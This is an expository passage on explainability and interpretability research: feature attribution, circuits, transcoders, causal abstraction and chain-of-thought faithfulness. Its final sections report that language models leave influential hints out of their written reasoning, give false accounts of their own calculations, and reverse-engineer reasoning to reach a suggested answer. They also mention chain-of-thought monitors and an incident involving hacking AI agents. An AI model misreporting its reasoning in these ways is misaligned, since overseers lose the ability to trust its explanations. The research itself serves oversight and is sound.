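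Another approach is to choose a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks that each read one feature. Suppose such a model's answer leads by 5 points, and changing its four features could reduce that lead by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The first two can vary freely, since together they reduce the lead by at most 3 points, but letting the third vary too could reduce it by 6, which is more than the lead. The smallest explanation therefore consists of the last two features. This method works only because the reductions add up. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends it to models whose features interact in small, separate groups. On HELOC, a set of credit records, the extended method's explanations contained 21% of the features on average and took 12 minutes. Removing features one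 by one left 55% and took 50 minutes.

Verifiers can also put bounds on SHAP scores. With 30 features, the formula for each score sums over more than 500 million sets of features, so most programs estimate it from samples. Boetius and colleagues instead group the sets, bound a feature's contribution across each group, and split groups until the bounds are tight enough. This removes the sampling error, but even with exact scores, a feature can score 1/6 both in a model that takes a majority vote and in one that checks whether the number of ones is odd.

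### The evidence against heuristic scores

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that a map which explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a popular variant called guided backpropagation hardly did until the randomisation reached the lower layers. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training examples right, although they could only guess on new ones. Some methods still produced maps that looked much like those of a network trained on the correct labels.

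Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later found two problems with the test. Strong activations in the lower layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random, so a faithful map should not change completely. Uninformative, noisy maps can also score well. A method that ignores the trained weights altogether is still discredited, but passing the test is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

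A stricter check tests whether the features a method picks out are enough to guarantee the model's prediction. It looks for counterexamples, which are inputs that share those features but get a different prediction. Ignatiev reports such a check for LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors uses sampling to find a nearly sufficient set of features. The models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On data about reoffending, 94% of LIME's explanations, 86% of SHAP's and 99% of those from Anchors had a counterexample. On lending data, the figures were 24%, 17% and 3%. In an animal dataset, Anchors explained the label "reptile" for a pit viper by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also lacks all four, but the model labels it an amphibian.

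These figures are somewhat unfair to the methods, which describe a model's behaviour near one input, while Ignatiev's check covers every possible input. But the results were still poor when Bassan and colleagues allowed only limited changes to each picture. Out of 100 pictures per dataset, Anchors gave a sufficient set for 25% on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. Anchors is designed only to find sets that are sufficient with high probability, and Ignatiev also describes a test of that weaker property on small neural networks, using explanations that Anchors rated about 99% reliable. On a dataset about income, an approximate count put their reliability at 67% over all inputs and 81% near the original one. The counting method has a large theoretical margin of error, though it is usually much more accurate in practice.

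### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline or average) and linear (roughly, when models are added together, so are their scores). The theorems show that, for a rich enough class of models, using such scores to infer how the model behaves when a feature changes may be no better than guessing, even if the scores are computed exactly.

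A small example shows why. Let x be a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two networks:

f(x) = ReLU(x)
g(x) = 4 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 5 ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 0.75, f and g both output 0.75, and both have an average output of 0.5. By completeness, the SHAP score of x is therefore 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for both functions. But raising x slightly increases f and decreases g. If x were an applicant's savings and the output a credit score, the same positive SHAP score would be compatible with advising the applicant to save slightly more under f and slightly less under g.

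The theorems show that a user can't rule out that the scores are misleading from the scores alone, and needs to know something else about the model. They do not show that scores mislead about every trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. In the example, running it at x = 0.76 is enough to answer the question.

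### Which uses survive

Defenders of feature scores can point to uses that need no guarantee. If a model is a sum of separate terms, SHAP correctly reports how far each term is from its average. Scores can also suggest what to test. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Anyone can then test whether the classifier relies on snow by editing the snow out of a picture.

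This use also has limits, because not every misleading cue is as easy to see and name as snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a misleading cue that the user does not already suspect, and found the methods ineffective, especially for cues such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to misleading cues in models that did not rely on them. A score can therefore be a reason to run an experiment, but experiments are still needed when a map looks clean.

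### The limits of formal explanations

A sufficient explanation avoids these errors, but it may be one of many. If 21 voters all vote yes, any 11 of them are a sufficient reason for the result, which gives 352,716 equally small explanations. Each omits ten people whose votes counted just as much. A company could choose the explanation that suits it best, such as one that omits an applicant's age when an equally valid one includes it.

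Finding the smallest set is also extremely hard. Refaeli and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Barceló and colleagues that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks. Deciding whether one set is sufficient is already a verification problem. To find the smallest, the program must also search for a set of a given size that works for all values of the other features. A picture with 784 pixels has more than 10¹²⁸ sets of 100 pixels. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem stays this hard even if each interaction in an additive model involves only a small, fixed number of features. Their faster method works because it also requires the interacting groups to be separate.

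Large explanations are hard to use even when they are correct, and few people could learn much from a list of 280 pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaces pixels with named concepts, but the result depends on how well a program can erase a concept from the model's internal representation. Bassan describes networks trained to output a small explanation along with each answer. This is faster, and the explanations are sufficient more often than those from heuristic methods, but training alone does not guarantee sufficiency.

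Whether an explanation is sufficient also depends on the set of allowed inputs. Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel of a digit change by at most 0.05, so a pixel outside the explanation might still matter if it changed by 0.5. If no allowed change alters the network's output, the empty set is a sufficient explanation. The result can also depend on which combinations of values are possible. If the first two bits of the majority vote always agree, either of them is a sufficient reason by itself. Someone explaining a loan decision therefore has to decide whether the allowed inputs include an 18-year-old with 20 years of work experience.

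Even a perfect explanation of this kind identifies which inputs were enough for the decision but doesn't describe how the network used them. Like the two altimeter programs, a network that outputs a majority vote could calculate the answer or look it up in a table, and its SHAP scores, sufficient explanations and contrastive explanations would be the same. Researchers have to examine the network's weights and activations to find out which method it uses.

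## Explaining a decision by the network's internal mechanism

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to describe the steps inside a network in terms people can understand. Their basic experiment is patching, in which a researcher runs the network on an input, replaces some activations with other values, lets the remaining layers run and checks whether the output changes.

In the two-unit distance network, the inputs 5 and 2 give h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, while the inputs 2 and 7 give h1 = 0 and h2 = 5. Copying h1 from the first run into the second raises the output from 5 to 8, so h1 can affect the output. But setting h1 to zero in the second run changes nothing, because h1 was already zero. A researcher who tried only that replacement might wrongly conclude that h1 never affects the output.

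### Circuits

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. One way to test the claim is to replace all activations outside the circuit with average values and check whether the behaviour survives. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the small language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit it describes consists of 26 attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

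When Wang and colleagues disabled heads in the last group, other heads took over much of their function. A part can therefore matter in normal operation even if removing it barely changes the output.

### Superposition

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, and so can a single unit, at least on the traditional view. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from a team at Anthropic, proposed that this happens because a network may represent more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is large it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular.

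Three concepts can share two units, for example, if their directions point 120° apart. To read off a concept, the network computes how far the activation vector extends along that concept's direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first concept is present, the three values are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU returns 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present, the values are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both concepts come out at half strength. The arrangement works well only when concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the units hard to interpret, since each one responds to at least two concepts.

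### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is correct, researchers have to recover the directions before they can read anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild each activation vector x from a few entries in a long list of directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f holds the strengths of the features, which in this context are directions taken to stand for concepts. Training minimises

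‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term keeps the copy accurate and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

An autoencoder can describe what a network represents at one point but not how an MLP layer turns some features into others. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that each feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing features through the layer produces circuits too large to analyze. They instead use a transcoder, which has the same form as an autoencoder but is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input rather than to reconstruct its own input.

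The cross-layer transcoder, described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, lets each feature contribute to every later MLP output as well. For layer ℓ,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))
ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) lists the feature activations, ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output, and E and D are tables of weights. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared error summed over the layers, plus the penalty

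λ Σ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where Dᵢ strings together all the output weights of feature i. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs a nearly fixed amount.

Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest transcoder, with 30 million features, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model Anthropic released in 2024. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. They also replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder, and tested the resulting network on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The two networks agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of these prompts.

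### Attribution graphs

A network that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to what the original did, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes", and copy the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

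Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature s has activation a(s), its contribution to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the direct paths between them. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming contributions. For example, if a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and weight 0.5, and a "capital" feature has activation 3 and weight 0.4, they contribute 2 and 1.2 to a "say Austin" feature.

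An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand. The graph shows what information attention carried from one word to another, but not why it carried information from that word.

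### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first identify the state and then recall its capital.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". Both routes lead to "say Austin" features and then to the answer. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip the "Texas" step.

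The graph describes the replacement network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results. To inhibit a group, they set its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

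In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one group of features for another. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features at the same point. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swaps to other places also worked, but the features for some places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

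The swap shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much of the original answer came through them rather than through the shortcut. Some measurements inside the network are also less informative than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values through a range of layers, and direct effects within that range automatically agree with the graph. The researchers therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

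The error nodes have no incoming arrows, so when part of the reasoning passes through one, the graph doesn't show what led to it. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and note that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the method found nothing wrong with a model, they would treat that as only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

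### Steps that a transcoder can skip

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the original model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. An arrow in the graph is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about one step, but a long chain of arrows is less reliable. Proving something about the original model from its replacement would require a bound on these differences.

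The training penalty can make an explanation less faithful to the network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose mechanism is known. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only first-layer features. These features responded to whole combinations of the four inputs, so the transcoder omitted the step that combines the two comparisons.

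Suppose one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. Its combined output weights have length √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features with outputs of length 1 have a total length of 2. The penalty therefore favours one early feature over two in sequence, even when the sequence is faithful to the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks about Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer version hid this exchange.

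The transcoder's training favours shortcuts, so in the Dallas example the direct link to Austin is more doubtful than the Texas step. The swap also gave separate evidence for the Texas step.

Some researchers now try to read intermediate concepts from the original model without training a replacement model. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages the effects of small changes in a layer's activations on later calculations, and uses that average to translate the activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, modify this method by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary. If "Texas" appeared in such a reading, researchers would still need a patching experiment to show that the model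 used that concept.

### Causal abstraction

The Dallas experiments informally compare the model with a two-step algorithm, which finds the state and then looks up its capital. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, made this kind of comparison precise. A researcher writes an algorithm A with an intermediate variable V, such as the state, and matches V to some part Z of the network N. For a base input b and a source input s, the test is whether

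N(b, with Z set to its value on s) = A(b, with V set to its value on s)

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a part of the algorithm and on the matching part of the network always has matching effects. With Dallas as the base and Oakland as the source, the algorithm outputs "Sacramento", so the network must too. In practice, researchers test many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the algorithm and the network agree, called interchange-intervention accuracy.

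This standard is stricter than matching outputs on ordinary inputs, because the algorithm must also predict what happens when someone interferes with the network. But several algorithms may still meet it. Suppose the matched part actually represents the state. A rival algorithm could use the city as its variable and look up the capital of that city's state in a single step. Both algorithms predict the same output for every swap of this kind, so the outputs can't distinguish them. For example, both predict "Sacramento" when the part is copied from an Oakland run and "Austin" when it is copied from a Houston run.

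### Several circuits in one network

Different circuits can also reproduce the same network. Consider one that receives two bits, a and b, and answers yes if its output y is above 1/4:

h1 = ReLU(a − b)
h2 = ReLU(b − a)
h3 = ReLU(a + b)
h4 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
y = ½(h1 + h2) + ½(h3 − 2h4)

The network answers yes exactly when the bits differ. With h3 and h4 removed, y is 1/2 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, so all four answers are still correct. They are also correct if h1 and h2 are removed instead. One circuit detects a 1 in exactly one position, and the other counts the ones and subtracts two if both bits are 1. Each passes the test of reproducing the network's behaviour by itself.

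*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases where several explanations fit the same network. It used networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for a program to list every candidate explanation. For one network that checked whether two bits differ, the researchers found dozens of circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and hundreds of ways to read a typical circuit as logic gates. When they started from candidate algorithms and searched for matching parts of the network, several algorithms passed the causal test, and a single algorithm could match several parts.

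Some of these explanations may be incomplete. The four-unit network contains both circuits, so a full account would include both. Further interventions can show that an account leaves one out. For example, if both bits are 1 and a researcher sets h4 to zero, y rises from 0 to 1 and the answer becomes wrong. Someone who believed that h1 and h2 alone determined y would have predicted no change. But a large model has too many parts for researchers to try every intervention, so they may not know which rival explanations they have failed to rule out.

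### How complex the matching map may be

Causal abstraction also requires a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this map may be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Roughly, different inputs produce different activations in a layer, so the activations identify the input. The map can therefore be built to compute what the algorithm would do and then select activations that make the network give that answer.

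Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the task with Mary and John. They reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy using language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, because the map performed the computation that the explanation attributed to the network.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. For instance, researchers may rotate the space of activations and assign some of the new coordinates to each variable. This assumes that the network stores concepts along directions in that space. If it stores one in a more complicated way, a linear search could miss it. Researchers can also limit the size of the map, or fit it on some inputs and test it on others. These restrictions assume that a map that performs the algorithm itself would exceed the size limit or fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

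Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that even a linear map can mislead. Suppose one activation, u, is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but has no effect on the rest of the network. Another activation, v, is always 0 on normal inputs, though changing it would change the answer. A researcher patches a California run with the Texas value along the diagonal direction (1, 1). This moves (u, v) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the change in v changes the answer as if the state had been swapped. But the network normally passes on the state through other activations, not through u or v.

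### Features in random networks

Scores for sparse autoencoders can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the activations of ordinary language models and of copies with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of features got similar scores for reconstruction accuracy and interpretability. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a written label to predict which texts activate a feature.

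A random network can do well on this test because its activations still depend on the words in the real text it receives. An autoencoder can find a direction that responds to the word "Dallas", and a label for it will be accurate, even though the network does nothing useful with that direction. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks. They also recommend measuring how abstract the features are, because a feature for one word is much less impressive than one for a legal argument.

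*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. They found apparent responses in its brain because they had deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

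The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same data from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but those weights. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both. Some of the rest may divide the same information differently. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas study, for example, was specific to law and government in Texas, and another run might have split the concept by geography instead. Still, researchers can't assume that a feature in one autoencoder corresponds to a fixed part of the model.

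The Dallas swap is better evidence than a label because Lindsey and colleagues trained their transcoder to reproduce activations, not to make the swap succeed. A random network also would not have answered "Austin" before the swap.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Many of these difficulties come from studying a second network in place of the first. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers mostly don't need the second network. He helped establish the traditional view of superposition, but now thinks he and others misread the original evidence.

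Part of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's article on the essay, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape common to both. He once found almost no readable neurons in the network's last layer. After changes to the architecture that kept the network's size and training data the same, he considers 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret.

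Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition suggests instead that a smaller network should mix more unrelated concepts in each neuron.

He reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of examples might think they were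 unrelated. The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job.

Critics doubted that this changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the paper on causal abstraction, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall situation. His team had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

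In November, Goodfire answered part of Potts's objection with measurements on a newer Qwen model, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main MLP components raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used them to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado, for example, looks very different from most random passages. In a harder test, the descriptions were used to predict a neuron's activation word by word where it was strong. Putting the predicted values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

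*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports a similar conclusion. It looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, since it usually took changes to many of them to make the model get a fact wrong.

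Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% estimate different things. A person could know the main function of every neuron and still not know how the neurons jointly produce an answer, much as a list of a bank's job titles does not explain why the bank refused a loan. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and many computations involve more than two neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

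If he is right, researchers could often avoid the errors and skipped steps that a transcoder introduces. They would still face rival explanations, which Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found in small networks even though they used no replacement network and could inspect every unit.

### Training a network to have readable circuits

Another option is to train the model with simpler connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with most weights forced to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A sparse autoencoder instead limits how many features are active, but each feature can still connect to everything.

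One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues checked circuits by replacing all activations outside them with their averages, and by removing the circuits to see whether the model failed. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models with similar prediction loss.

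Gao and colleagues estimate that these sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model would produce a matching change in the ordinary one. The early results were promising, but the explanation again depends on how well the sparse model represents the ordinary one.

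## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Most leading language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this text, unlike a list of activations. Developers train models to write long chains because this improves their answers to hard problems. They also use other models to monitor the chains for signs of misbehaviour. According to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI has said its monitor would probably have caught the AI agents behind a hacking incident at the company Hugging Face if the monitor had been running at the time.

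A model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, like any other text, and that text can be persuasive without describing what the network computed.

### Three claims about a chain of thought

Someone who trusts a chain of thought may believe that it is a valid argument for the answer, that the model used it to reach the answer, or that it mentions everything that mattered. Each of these can be true without the other two. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse a loan only if repayments would exceed 40% of income, and a language model refuses an applicant:

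| Chain of thought | What happened in the model | Valid | Used | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Repayments are 44% of income, which is over 40%, so refuse." | The postcode settled the answer before the model wrote anything. | Yes | No | No |
| "Repayments are 34% of income, which is over 40%, so refuse." | The model took its answer from this text, but the applicant's age led it to write the mistake. | No | Yes | No |
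| "The postcode is 1100 and repayments are 34% of income, so refuse." | The postcode settled the answer before the model wrote anything. | No | No | Yes |

A valid argument is enough for someone who only wants a correct answer, so a formal proof written by a model can be trustworthy however the model found it. A regulator looking for discrimination needs the written reasoning to be complete, at least about whether postcode and age affected the answer. Researchers use "faithful" both for reasoning that the model used and for reasoning that leaves out nothing important, so two faithfulness scores may measure different things.

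### Planting a hint

A hint test checks whether a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A when given the hint, the researcher looks for a mention of the hint in the chain of thought.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They either suggested a wrong answer to the model or gave it worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers read mentioned the suggestion or the pattern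 in the examples.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and a message that gave the answer and said it had been obtained without authorisation. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

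Newer tests of this kind can give much higher rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 95.5% of its chains of thought and 72.5% of its final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a user who saw only the answers would not have learned of the hints. Much of the gap between 39% and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1 is probably due to how acknowledgments were counted. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, explains that *Lie to Me* searched for keywords related to the hint, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether the model described relying on it. A chain that repeats the professor's opinion and then argues for A on other grounds would pass a keyword search without admitting any influence.

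*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short text leaves out most of a network's computation, and the hint may have worked by changing which arguments the model wrote down, in which case the model did use its chain of thought. This is a good reason not to call every omission a false explanation, but a reader who needs to know about the hint still can't learn about it from the text.

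The test also says little about single answers. Suppose a model chooses A 40% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with it. If p₁ is the rate with the hint and p₀ the rate without it, then at least

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 20%

of the A answers given with the hint depended on it, assuming that the hint did not also prevent some A answers. Nobody can tell from the rates which ones they were. And a model that always admits to using a planted hint might still leave out influences that nobody thought to test.

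### Editing the text

Researchers can test whether a model uses its chain of thought by changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. This is similar to patching, but it changes words instead of activations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, cut chains short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the text, or replaced it with dots.

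The results varied greatly between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, having a chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three of the eight tasks, including easy school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On most tasks, larger models relied on their chains of thought less than smaller ones did.

Editing a model's chain of reasoning gives evidence about whether the model uses the chain, but doesn't show whether the chain leaves anything out. If someone changes "44%" to "34%" in the first chain of the bank example and the model still refuses, the percentage probably did not matter, although the model might have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so. If the answer does change, the model may have relied on the whole argument or just copied the last line. Neither result would reveal that the applicant's age had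 influenced what the model wrote.

Extra text can also help a model regardless of what the words mean, because each token gives the network more activations to calculate with. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler dots in 2023, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that filler numbers helped Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. With no written reasoning allowed, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 77% to about 89% when the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each problem. So when a model does better with longer text, that does not prove it used the text's meaning. Davies and Bearman recommend combining hint tests, edits and rewording, since each can miss problems that another detects.

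### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with its internal mechanism. In the work that traced the steps from Dallas to Austin, Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other determined the last digit of the sum, 5, from the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

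When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That is a valid argument for 95, but the graph showed no such procedure. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and, separately, learned to add by getting better at predicting the answers.

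Since the model wrote this account after answering, the account could not have caused the answer. The example is therefore evidence against trusting a model's description of its own past calculation, but weaker evidence against trusting a chain of thought written before the answer. A second example from the same work involves such a chain. The researchers asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to find a cosine that fit. The text looks like a calculation leading to 4, and the model may well have used it to produce the final answer, but it does not show where the 0.8 came from.

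### Why a hard problem may force a model to write

These failures mostly involve answers the model could produce, or hints it could follow, without writing much. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on hard problems a model does have to write out its reasoning, because it needs the text as working memory.

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it writes. Attention can bring in results from earlier tokens, but each further step uses another layer, so a long calculation eventually reaches the last one. To carry a result back to the first layer, the model has to write a token and read it as input. If each layer can do one step, a model with 100 layers that needs 1,000 steps in sequence has to pass intermediate results through its text at least nine times. Tokens used only for counting allow more calculations in parallel, but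 not a longer sequence of them.

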